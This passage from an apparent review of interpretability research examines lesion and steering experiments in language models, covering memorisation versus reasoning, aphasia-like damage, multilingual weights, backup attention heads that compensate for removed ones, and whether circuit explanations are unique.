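Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, edited a model's weights instead of its activations. Their method relies on the curvature of the loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces. The loss has high curvature in directions that many texts depend on, because a slight change to the weights in such a direction raises the average loss steeply. If only one memorised passage depends on a direction, the same change hardly affects the average loss.

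The researchers split weight matrices in the MLPs of three layers of OLMo-2 7B into components and ranked these by estimated curvature. They kept the top components that together accounted for 60 per cent of the total curvature and deleted the rest. The model's training data is public, so they could find passages it had memorised.

Before the edit, the model continued 99.9 per cent of these passages for 48 tokens without a mistake. Afterwards it managed 3.4 per cent. Across a wider set of tasks, the edited model kept the following share of its original scores:

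| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text in the prompt (open-book) | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory (closed-book) | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Some of the damage was very narrow. In a word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original and reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Recall of rare facts fell more than recall of common ones. For example, accuracy in naming companies' chief executives fell by 78 per cent, while accuracy in naming countries' largest cities changed little.

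General damage does not explain the loss of recitation. The curvature edit raised perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 19.0 to 22.8, and left the model able to complete 16 per cent of a set of historical quotations. An existing method for suppressing memorised text raised perplexity slightly more, to 23.6, but the model could still complete 60 per cent of the quotations. However, deleting the components that ranked weakest on a simpler measure, which ignores curvature, worked almost as well as the curvature edit, with a perplexity of 22.5 and 17.5 per cent of the quotations completed.

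The recitation score probably exaggerates how fragile recitation is, because a single wrong token makes the whole passage count as wrong. If each token independently had a 93 per cent chance of being right, only about 3 per cent of the 48-token passages would be perfect (0.93^48). The quotations required only eight tokens each, and completing 16 per cent of them corresponds, on the same assumption, to about 80 per cent accuracy per token. Measured per token, recitation may be no more fragile than arithmetic or closed-book recall.

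The contrast between recitation and logic is a single dissociation, so it might mean only that logic tolerates damage better. However, Merullo and colleagues have some evidence that the deleted components mattered for particular tasks. Before the edit, the tasks that later suffered most already interacted more strongly with the low-curvature components.

A reverse dissociation would require an edit that impairs logic but spares recitation. The obvious candidate is deleting the high-curvature components, but most texts depend on these, so recitation would probably suffer too. If recitation depends on every part that logic does, plus others, no lesion can impair logic and spare recitation. In that case, failing to find a reverse dissociation would not show that the two abilities depend on exactly the same parts.

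Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, do report opposite impairments, though they tested factual recall rather than recitation. They disabled the parts of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that were more active during recall, then those more active during reasoning, and then a random set of the same size.

| Parts disabled | Recall | Reasoning |
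|---|---|---|
| Recall parts | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning parts | −3% | −14% |
| Random parts | −2% | −2% |

This apparent double dissociation rests on only 30 questions of each kind, so a 15 per cent drop amounts to four or five questions. The two sets also differed in more than the need to reason. Many of the reasoning questions were puzzles about unfamiliar languages such as Chickasaw, while a typical recall question asked for the capital of France, so some of the "reasoning" parts may simply respond to unfamiliar words. The paper's claim that early layers handle recall and later ones handle reasoning is also doubtful, because two of the three layers it consistently classifies as reasoning layers are the very early layers 1 and 2.

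Changing one quantity can also have opposite effects on memory and reasoning. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, subtracted a model's average internal state on memory questions from its average on reasoning questions. Adding the resulting direction to Llama-3-8B's internal state raised its accuracy on a set of reasoning questions from 24.2 to 33.5 per cent. Subtracting it raised accuracy on a set of memory questions from 41.1 to 48.3 per cent. In tests on four models, subtracting more of the direction improved performance on the memory questions but worsened it on school mathematics problems with altered numbers.

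The model's position along this direction has opposite effects on memory and reasoning. Fartale and colleagues' lesions could have had opposite effects without either removing a dedicated component, if one pushed the model towards the memory end and the other towards the reasoning end.

We also cannot combine the results of Hong and colleagues with the weight edit to make a double dissociation between memory and reasoning, because the two studies separate these abilities differently. Hong and colleagues count school mathematics as reasoning, whereas the weight edit impaired mathematics along with the recall of facts. Solving a word problem requires both a plan and correct arithmetic, and the sheep example shows that a model can get the arithmetic wrong while still planning correctly.

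### Language and three kinds of reasoning

A much larger experiment avoids the problem of a single balance by comparing more than two abilities. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks. They sorted the tasks into four domains that depend on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

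Every task consisted of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each neuron, the researchers calculated:

score = (activation on one problem − activation on the other) × gradient

The gradient measures how quickly the model's preference for the right answer changes with the neuron's activation. A neuron therefore scores highly only if it responds differently to the two problems and the answer is sensitive to that difference. The score estimates the effect of activation patching without a separate run for every neuron.

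The researchers took the top 0.1 per cent of neurons for one task, replaced their activations with those from the other problem in each pair, and measured accuracy on all the other tasks. The table shows the average fall in accuracy.

| Source of the neurons | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
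| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Overall, accuracy fell by 25.9 per cent within domains and 2.5 per cent across them. The pattern held in each model. It also held whether the researchers set the neurons to zero or to their average value, unlike the effect of Yavuz's capital-city neurons.

A single shared quantity can't explain these results if each ability either always rises or always falls as that quantity increases. A lesion can only raise or lower the quantity, so at least two of the four lesions must move it in the same direction. Of those two, the lesion that moves it further should impair the other lesion's domain at least as much as that other lesion does. But lesioning a domain's own neurons impaired it far more than lesioning another domain's neurons did. This argument works for any three abilities with mutually selective lesions, but not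 for two, so it can't rule out a single shared quantity behind the recall and reasoning result.

Of these studies, this one also comes closest to establishing distinct components. The researchers chose the neurons using one task and tested them on others, so the test results did not influence the choice. When they grouped the tasks by neuron overlap, without using the domain labels, the groups largely matched the four domains.

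But the components may be narrower than the domain names suggest. The average overlap in top neurons was only 12.9 per cent between tasks in the same domain, compared with 3.0 per cent between domains, so even related tasks relied mostly on different neurons. The tasks may share a smaller step, such as producing a number, which would help with both arithmetic and predicting the output of a program.

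Han and colleagues reran the analysis on GPT-2 to check whether shared vocabulary within each domain could explain their results. GPT-2 is an old model that represents word meanings but could not do the reasoning tasks. The analysis separated language from the other domains but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. This is weak evidence against the vocabulary explanation, because a model that can't do the reasoning tasks wouldn't have neurons that support correct answers to them, whatever the cause of the pattern in larger models. A statistical control for prompt similarity is more helpful, since neuron overlap still carried information about the domain beyond what prompt similarity provided. The most useful test would mix domains and answer types, for example by asking physics questions with numerical answers.

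*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) compares knowledge of a language's rules with everything people use language for, such as reasoning. Han and colleagues summarise its result as some degree of separation between the two. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) argues that reasoning about other people's minds and understanding implied meanings draw on the same network. Its experiments on 20 models compare removing this network with removing the least active units, which is a weak control because removing those units should have little effect.

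### Lesions that imitate aphasia

Three studies from 2026 tested whether damaged language models develop the syndromes that follow brain injury. In Broca's aphasia, speech is halting and ungrammatical. In Wernicke's aphasia, it is fluent but makes little sense. If damage to different parts of a model reliably produced the two syndromes, this would be a double dissociation between something like grammar and something like meaning.

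In January 2026, Wang, Zheng and colleagues claimed to have found such a correspondence in their paper *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*. They trained copies of two models on transcripts of patients with each syndrome and noted which units contributed most to the training. They then disabled up to 2 per cent of these units in the original models. The models were OLMo, an ordinary transformer, and OLMoE, which divides each MLP into 64 "experts" and sends each token to eight of them.

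The researchers measured the damage with the Aphasia Quotient, a clinical score out of 100 that combines tests of spontaneous speech, comprehension, repetition and naming. Disabling the chosen units lowered the score more than disabling the same number of random ones. But a single overall score can show only that one lesion is more severe than another, so it cannot show a dissociation. In OLMo, the Broca and Wernicke lesions had similar scores, and in OLMoE the Wernicke lesion was more harmful. An independent classifier distinguished the syndromes, but the researchers applied it to the copies trained on patients' speech, not to the damaged models. The evidence for different symptoms after damage comes from a few sample answers.

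In May, *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* reported on 19 symptoms separately, in five models with about a billion parameters each. The symptoms did not combine as they do in patients. Of 306 human texts assessed by experts, 50 fitted a classical syndrome, compared with none of the 255 texts from the models. Thirty-three pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in the human texts, compared with three in the models' texts. The damaged models also got stuck repeating themselves in 43 per cent of answers, compared with 11 per cent for patients and healthy speakers combined.

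The same study has one of the better controls for overall damage. Attention and feed-forward lesions still produced different mixtures of symptoms after the researchers matched them for total symptoms or answer length. A single scale of severity therefore can't explain the difference. The difference was small, though, at 3.7 percentage points across the whole symptom profile.

In October, *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* took a more direct approach by searching for lesions that produced a chosen syndrome. A classifier scored how closely a model's retelling of Cinderella, or its instructions for making a sandwich, resembled patients' speech. The search first disabled each attention head alone and ranked them by the result. It then disabled more and more heads in that order until the classifier gave the target syndrome a probability above one half, and finally restored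 any heads that weren't needed.

The search succeeded in 38 of 42 settings, which covered seven models, two tasks and three targets: Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia, and aphasia of any kind. Human experts agreed with 90 per cent of the classifier's labels. But a search through so many combinations of heads will tend to find one to which the classifier gives the target label, much as Juola and Plunkett found opposite deficits among the most extreme results of a thousand random lesions.

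Further tests suggest that this is largely what happened. The Broca and Wernicke lesions shared 517 heads across 13 comparisons, three times as many as expected by chance. When removing a head made a model sound more like a Broca patient, it usually made the model sound more like a Wernicke patient too. When the researchers gave the damaged models new prompts, the answers were generally worse, but only 1 of 184 showed the intended syndrome. The lesions had not removed a component for grammar or for meaning that the models also needed to answer other prompts.

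Steering worked better. The researchers computed a direction for each syndrome from patients' transcripts and tested it on prompts they had not used to choose the steering strength or layer. For each syndrome, the table shows the number of answers that at least one of two experts assigned to it.

| Steered towards | Broca-like answers | Wernicke-like answers |
|---|---|---|
| Broca's aphasia | 44 of 76 | 9 of 76 |
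| Wernicke's aphasia | 13 of 77 | 44 of 77 |

This double dissociation carries over to new prompts, so it supports two separable factors, though they may be factors of style. A model that can imitate Shakespeare can presumably imitate a patient, and a direction computed from patients' speech may make it do so without impairing any of its abilities. To distinguish imitation from impairment, researchers could check whether a model steered towards Broca's aphasia also gets worse at recognising ungrammatical sentences.

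In the same study, removing the matching aphasia direction from a damaged model stopped it from showing the syndrome in 53 of 54 cases, but removing a random direction as a control did the same in 50 or 51 cases. The result therefore does not show that the direction and the missing heads belong to one mechanism. In both experiments, the models mostly produced gibberish instead of recovering normal speech.

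### Shared and language-specific parts

Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for parts of a model that serve one language or several (*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*). They trained six models further on English, Chinese and French, and identified weights important for all three languages and others important mainly for one. They then set the top 1 per cent of each group to zero.

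They measured the effect by testing how well a model's internal states for *The Little Prince* predicted brain scans of 112 people listening to the same text in their native language. Damaging the shared weights reduced the accuracy of these predictions by 60 per cent on average. Damaging the weights for one language had a smaller effect, which was greatest for native speakers of that language. Damaging the English or French weights also affected the other of those two languages more than it affected Chinese.

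The result for the shared weights is weak evidence about what those weights do, because disabling them nearly destroyed the model. In Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. A model that can no longer process text will predict brain activity badly, whatever the disabled weights did. Disabling the same number of random weights did much less harm, but this control did not match the amount of damage.

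Cui and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call for lesions of graded size and controls with the same overall loss of performance. For example, they could shrink the shared lesion until perplexity only doubled, enlarge the random lesion until it also doubled it, and compare the predictions. If the shared lesion still harmed the predictions more, general damage would not be the reason.

The language-specific lesions are more informative because they left the models working. Each lesion affected its own language most, which supports separable factors. The method was also less circular than in many of these studies, because the researchers selected weights for their role in predicting words, then tested the lesioned models on predicting brain scans. But different languages use different words, so some of these weights may simply process French or Chinese vocabulary rather than a distinct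 kind of grammar.

In *When Less Language is More* (2025), researchers removed the part of a model's state specific to the prompt's language from the middle layers, then restored it in later layers so that the model would still answer in the right language. Reasoning improved in several languages. This is a single dissociation between language and reasoning, and it suggests that the middle layers can reason without the language-specific signal.

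### The cases compared

In the last column, "different dependence" means only that the responses do not depend in the same way on one shared quantity.

| Study | Responses compared | Pattern | Main control | Strongest conclusion supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vennemeyer and colleagues | Praise and sycophantic agreement | Double | Effects on the other behaviours | Separable factors |
| Vennemeyer and colleagues | Sycophantic and genuine agreement | Double, but limited by floor and ceiling | Harder test with room to move | Separable factors, possibly agreement and truth |
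| Merullo and colleagues | Recitation and logic | Single | Other edits with similar perplexity | Different dependence |
| Fartale and colleagues | Recall and reasoning | Double, on 30 questions each | Random parts, same number | Different dependence |
| Hong and colleagues | Memory and reasoning | Opposite effects of one direction | Several datasets and models | One quantity can affect both |
| Han and colleagues | Language and three kinds of reasoning | Double, between all four domains | Other tasks, three kinds of ablation | Separable factors, with some evidence of distinct components |
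| Wang and colleagues | Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia | None, on one overall score | Random units, same number | None of the three |
| *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* | Symptoms after attention and feed-forward damage | Double, but small | Matched number of symptoms | Separable factors |
| *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models*, lesions | Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia | Double, only on the original prompt | New prompts | Different dependence at most |
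| *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models*, steering | Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia | Double | New prompts | Separable factors, possibly of style |
| Cui and colleagues | English, Chinese and French | Double, with overlap | Random weights, same number | Separable factors |
| *When Less Language is More* | Language and reasoning | Single | Check on the language of the answer | Different dependence |

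## Why can several sets of components explain the same result?

Researchers can find a real, selective effect and still name the wrong component. When they remove one component of a model, others may compensate, so a component the model normally uses can look unnecessary. Different sets of components may also pass the same tests, and then researchers can't tell from those tests which set produces the result.

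### Heads that make up for a loss

The best-known case of compensation comes from GPT-2 small, on the task Mahale later used to compare circuit-finding methods. A typical prompt begins with Mary and John going to the store and ends with "John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this ability to 26 attention heads. Some of them detect that "John" has appeared twice, and others use that information to turn attention away from "John". Three "name mover" heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

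Removing all the name movers should have ruined the answer, but the model's margin for "Mary" over "John" fell by only 5 per cent. Eight other heads, which Wang and colleagues called backup name movers, were now copying the name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the change on their own set of prompts:

| | Model intact | Three name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
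| Margin for the right name | 2.57 | 2.29 |
| Direct contribution of the eight backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |

Gong and colleagues then removed the name movers again, but held the backups at the outputs they had produced in the intact model. The margin fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response had been protecting the answer. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

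Removing one part of a model can change what later parts do, because later parts take the output of earlier ones as input. The name movers normally add a signal for "Mary" to the residual stream, and some later heads respond to that signal by lowering the score for "Mary". Without the name movers, the signal is weaker, so these heads lower the score less, while the backup heads raise it more. The model also rescales its final state before producing an output, which can amplify whatever is left. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) identified this rescaling as one source of repair. It isn't the main source here, because Gong and colleagues picked out the backups more accurately when they kept the rescaling fixed.

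Wang and colleagues suspected that backups came from dropout, a training technique that disables random parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ruled this out as a general explanation by finding compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They used factual prompts, such as which sport a player is known for. In one example, they replaced the output of the attention block in layer 18 with its output on other prompts, and the attention block in layer 20 then contributed more than before. Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the model's top answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two responses together made up for about 70 per cent of the drop in that score.

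### Two parts, removed separately and together

Suppose a response depends on two parts, a and b, both equal to 1 in the intact model. The table shows how far the response falls from its normal value of 1 under three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Remove a | Remove b | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either part is enough: max(a, b) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Each part supplies half: (a + b) / 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
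| Both parts are needed: min(a, b) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, a researcher who removed one part at a time would conclude that neither matters, although the response disappears when both are removed. The parts are redundant, so the joint effect is larger than the sum of the separate effects. In the last row, the joint effect is smaller than that sum.

Both patterns occur in real models. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) describes two heads in Pythia-14M, a very small model, that attend to the word that settles an ambiguous word's meaning. After 2,000 training steps, removing both heads disturbed their layer's representations much more than removing either one alone. By the end of training, removing one particular head disturbed them nearly as much as removing both, so the redundancy had mostly disappeared.

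*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence by looking up what came next the last time. In four models, removing either the five strongest induction heads or the rest of the group they work with did substantial damage. The sum of these two effects was well above the effect of removing the whole group, as expected if the ability needs both parts.

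A joint effect larger than the sum of the separate effects doesn't prove that one part takes over from another. If the response is min(1, a + b), the numbers are the same as in the first row, but b does exactly what it did before a was removed. There was more signal than the response needed, as in a heart with spare receptors. To tell these cases apart, the researcher has to make the two checks that Gong and colleagues made: whether b changes when a is gone, and whether preventing that change makes the damage worse.

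Compensation can also create a false dissociation. Suppose a head copies names in two tasks, but the model has backups for it in only one. Removing the head then impairs only the task without backups, so the head looks specialized for that task. If a second head has backups only in the other task, removing each head in turn would produce a double dissociation, even though both heads do the same job in both tasks. Something like this probably happened with the unit Medler and colleagues found, which responded to two kinds of argument but seemed to matter for only one.

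### Backups or counterweights?

Ahmad and colleagues argue that compensating parts are already active in the intact model, and that removing another part only changes what they respond to. If so, the word "backup" is misleading, because it suggests a part that stays idle until something fails.

They tested this in four models that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the preference for the right answer. The researchers turned the signal in these neurons down in steps, from its normal strength (λ = 1) through zero to the signal for the opposite answer (λ = −1), and measured the contributions of later parts. A part that switches on in an emergency should stay level until the signal falls far enough, and then rise. Most of the contributions followed a straight line instead:

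contribution = c + γ × λ

Here c and γ are constants for each part. If γ is negative, Ahmad and colleagues call the part a counterweight. With c = 1 and γ = −3, for example, it contributes −2 in the intact model and +1 when the signal is gone. Someone who compared only those two conditions would think the part had started compensating for the lost signal, though it followed the same rule in both.

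Of the 81 later parts that the signal could reach, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at two intermediate strengths to within about 9 per cent of their range. Ahmad and colleagues could test ten of the heads involved in the "Mary" task in GPT-2 small. Seven followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights. The results of Gong and colleagues fit this account fairly well, since the backups already contributed something in the intact model and their contribution grew as more name movers were removed. But Ahmad and colleagues studied only tasks with a single-word answer, so the rule may not hold for longer outputs.

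If they are right, "backup name mover" describes what a head does in a damaged model and may not describe what the head normally does. Wang and colleagues speculated that heads that lower the right name's score make the model less confident, which reduces the penalty when it is wrong.

Some parts of a language model routinely oppose each other. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer has just written, on nearly every token and without ablation. If a layer adds 10 units of some signal and the next layer takes away 3, removing the first layer also removes the need for the correction, so the output loses 7 units instead of 10. GPT-2 was one of the two families without this pattern, so this pattern can't explain the backups in GPT-2 small.

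### Compensation and model size

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, worked out how much each kind of response restores. They used the "Mary" task again and compared six Pythia models, which had all trained on the same text in the same order. Since removing ten heads may be a large loss in one model and a small loss in another, they compared the models at the same loss, 0.5 units of the margin. The approximate results for the smallest and largest models were:

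| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution removed | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Restored because other heads lowered the right name less | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Restored by all other changes | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Loss left in the output | none | 0.38 |

The small model fully made up for the loss, overshooting slightly. Its suppressing heads normally lowered the margin by about 1.1 units, so less suppression could raise it substantially. In the largest model, these heads lowered the margin by only about 0.2 units.

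Larger models don't always look more fragile. Removing the five strongest induction heads reduced GPT-2 large's ability to continue repeated sequences by only 3.6 per cent, while some smaller models lost up to 63.7 per cent. This does not necessarily contradict evidence that larger models are more fragile, because five heads are a smaller share of a large model and the experiment did not adjust for this. Researchers therefore have to measure compensation for each model and task, rather than correct for it by a standard amount.

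### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Even without compensation, several explanations may fit the results of an experiment. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examined this in networks small enough to check every possibility. The main network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise.

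XOR can be built from simpler steps in several ways. One way is to check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. Both algorithms give the same output, and the question is which one the network uses and where.

Méloux and colleagues first tried locating subnetworks before interpreting them. They ran every subnetwork on its own and kept the 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they looked for ways to read every neuron as a logical step, such as "both are 1", consistent with the neurons feeding into it. They found 45,543 readings in total, an average of about 536 per subnetwork.

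They then started from two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that might carry out the steps of each. To test a match, they replaced those neurons' values with their values from another input and checked that the output changed just as it would if the corresponding value in the algorithm were replaced. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

The count of 45,543 readings probably exaggerates the problem. A subnetwork passed the first test if its output was right, so adding an idle neuron to a working subnetwork would produce another that passed. XOR also has only four input combinations, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss, because they passed the kind of intervention test that researchers use to support causal claims about language models.

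When Méloux and colleagues widened the networks' hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network to compute several logical functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions. A language model is much larger than these networks but also performs far more tasks with the same weights, so we can't tell from these experiments whether it would have more explanations or fewer.

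### Separate neurons that flip the same answer

Yavuz looked for alternatives in real language models. After his study of capital cities, he ran a second one on questions that take two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to work out that the main character is Simba and then that Scar killed Simba's father. For each question, he chose 12 neurons and replaced their values with those from the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" If the model then preferred "Simba" to "Scar", he counted the answer as flipped.

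Overwriting all 12 neurons flipped the answers to 10 of 11 questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 10 of 11 in Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 in Gemma-3-1B. Overwriting 12 random neurons never flipped an answer. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 and found that the full group was rarely necessary. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that flipped the answer had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma.

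Two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip the answer for 3 of the 10 flipped questions in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma. If one researcher had found only the first subset and another only the second, each could have reported theirs as the place where the model computes the answer, with equally good evidence.

Disjoint subsets were more common when the model was less confident. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions with an original margin below 4, but only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. This is only suggestive, because Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results and the questions also differed in other ways.

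However, the same pattern would appear if the neurons' effects simply added up. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5. If the margin is 1.2, any three neurons flip the answer, and the group contains four separate sets of three. If the margin is 4.2, flipping the answer takes nine neurons, and any two sets of nine must overlap. In general, if effects add up, two separate subsets can each flip the answer only when the whole group's effect is more than twice the margin. In Yavuz's data, the effects nearly added up. The whole group's effect was typically about 1.5 times the margin in Qwen, where separate subsets were least common, and 1.8 to 1.9 times the margin in the other two models.

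Two subsets that each flip the answer may therefore be two halves of one mechanism that is stronger than it needs to be to flip it, rather than two separate mechanisms. Similarly, a tissue with many spare receptors can respond almost fully through either half of them, even if they are all the same kind. Yavuz also chose the 12 neurons mainly for their individual effects, so other subsets that flip the answer may include neurons he left out.

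### How much does non-uniqueness matter?

If a model contains two circuits for the same job, finding both is a success. Wang and colleagues discuss a model in which two identical circuits run side by side and either is enough to produce the model's behaviour. A researcher who describes only one can reproduce that behaviour perfectly, but the full explanation includes both. Descriptions of the two circuits conflict only if each circuit is presented as the only one.

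They proposed a test called completeness for this kind of omission. The researcher removes the same heads from the proposed circuit and from the whole model, and compares the results. If the whole model still works but the circuit doesn't, the circuit is missing something. Their circuit passed when they chose the heads at random or removed one type of head at a time. But when they searched for the most damaging set of heads to remove, the circuit's margin differed from the whole model's by as much as 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original margin.

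Non-uniqueness also threatens claims about function less than claims about location. A component need not sit in one place, so two groups of neurons that carry out the same step might both belong to it. Black could establish that the H2 receptor existed without knowing where it was in the cell. But Méloux and colleagues found different algorithms as well as different locations, and this argument does not help when two accounts describe different steps.

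Méloux and colleagues consider the more relaxed view that an explanation only has to help people predict and control the model. This is close to the position of Williams and colleagues on dividing up networks, and it seems reasonable for someone who wants to steer a model. But a researcher who wants to claim that a model contains a particular component needs more evidence if another explanation predicts the existing results equally well without it. That evidence has to come from an experiment for which the two explanations predict different outcomes.

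### Stating what a causal claim assumes

Economists who claim to have measured a cause normally say what has to be true for their data to support that claim. These conditions are called identification assumptions because they allow the data to identify one answer among several. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want the same practice in mechanistic interpretability. They ask authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, and list the assumptions it depends on. Authors should test each main assumption, show how much the conclusions depend on it, or say what finding would count against it. They should also explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

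For the study of GPT-2 small, the list would include these assumptions:

- the heads in the circuit are the only route by which the model finds the name;
- intervening on one route does not bring another into play;
- the margin between the two names captures the ability in question.

The backup heads show that the second assumption can be false. Writing that assumption down would have given researchers a reason to look for these heads.

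Lin and Liu also audited published work. One person read ten papers, chosen to cover four kinds of method, and found none with a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Eight of the ten at least partly treated a good score on some test as showing that the causal claim was right. One such test is how well a circuit reproduces the model's output. Two people then assessed 30 papers and again found no such section. They counted 19 to 26 that relied on a test score in this way, depending on how they settled disagreements.

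The second audit is weak evidence because the assessors saw only each paper's abstract and basic details, and abstracts seldom mention the sections that follow. The two assessors also often disagreed about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions. A paper can also address an assumption without giving it a heading. Wang and colleagues reported the backup heads, proposed the completeness test, and admitted that their circuit failed the hardest version of it, yet Lin and Liu say that Wang and colleagues never engaged with the problem of parallel pathways.

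Lin and Liu discuss several objections. Researchers who see their work as engineering can avoid the requirement by not making causal claims. Others may think it is too early for formal rules, but Lin and Liu reply that they ask only for assumptions that the experiments already depend on. They accept that authors might copy out standard lists without thinking, so they want reviewers to check whether the assumptions are specific and testable. Their proposal is one of several attempts to set standards. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) suggest a common framework for evaluating claims about mechanisms in their large survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

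### Experiments that separate the rival accounts

Removing parts in pairs is the most direct test for compensation, but there are many pairs. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and therefore 10,296 pairs, and some backups appear only after several heads have gone. Gong and colleagues reduce the work by starting from heads that someone has already identified. They measure the effect of removing each other head twice, once in the intact model and once with the known heads gone:

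score = effect with the known heads removed − effect in the intact model

A backup scores highly, while a head that never matters, or matters equally in both conditions, scores about zero. When Gong and colleagues compared a known backup with another head chosen at random, the backup had the higher score 94 per cent of the time. The figure was 67 per cent for the best method that examined only the intact model. Removing three other heads did similar damage but did not reveal the backups, so the score was not just measuring general disruption. On a wider range of tasks and known heads, though, the scores had an average correlation of only 0.12 with how much repair each head did, so the method is better for suggesting candidates than for confirming them.

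*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) adds a useful control in a vision model. It compares each ablation with a disturbance of the same size in the same place that is unrelated to what the block had computed. Compensation depended on the content that was lost, not just on the size of the disturbance.

If a head seems to matter for only one of two tasks, the researcher can remove it together with its backups and test both tasks again. If the head contributes to both tasks and the backups were hiding its effect on one, performance on both should now drop. The researcher also has to remove the backups alone, since their removal may affect the tasks by itself.

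Replacing a part's activation with a well-chosen alternative can help show what the part does, as it did for Yavuz's capital-city neurons. But in his second study, substituting values from an unrelated two-step question reduced the margin by about 85 to 92 per cent. Much of the effect on the *Lion King* question may therefore have come from disrupting "Scar" rather than from supplying "Simba".

Those neurons might push a particular name towards the output, or they might signal that the model should stop after the first step. Either would move the model towards "Simba" when the new values come from the question about the main character of *The Lion King*. Taking the values from a one-step question whose answer is "France" could distinguish the two explanations. The model should move towards "France" if the neurons carry a name, but still towards "Simba" if they signal that one step is enough.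 Running this test on two separate subsets would also show whether both do the same job.

Researchers can also test the same group of neurons on tasks they did not use to find it. Yavuz's groups had very similar effects when he reworded the same question. On other two-step questions, their effect was 9 to 18 per cent of the margin, compared with 152 to 189 per cent on the question used to find them. The groups are therefore unlikely to be a general component that handles the first step of any two-step question.

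An explanation of a function can also yield predictions, even when nobody knows every part that carries it out. According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 small finds the right name by ruling out the one that has appeared twice. If so, it should make mistakes when both names appear twice. They tested this by adding a sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", before the one in which John gives something to Mary. The model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent, so the added length did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of these prompts without studying the circuit. But the result supports their account of what the model does, whether the name movers or the backups copy the name.
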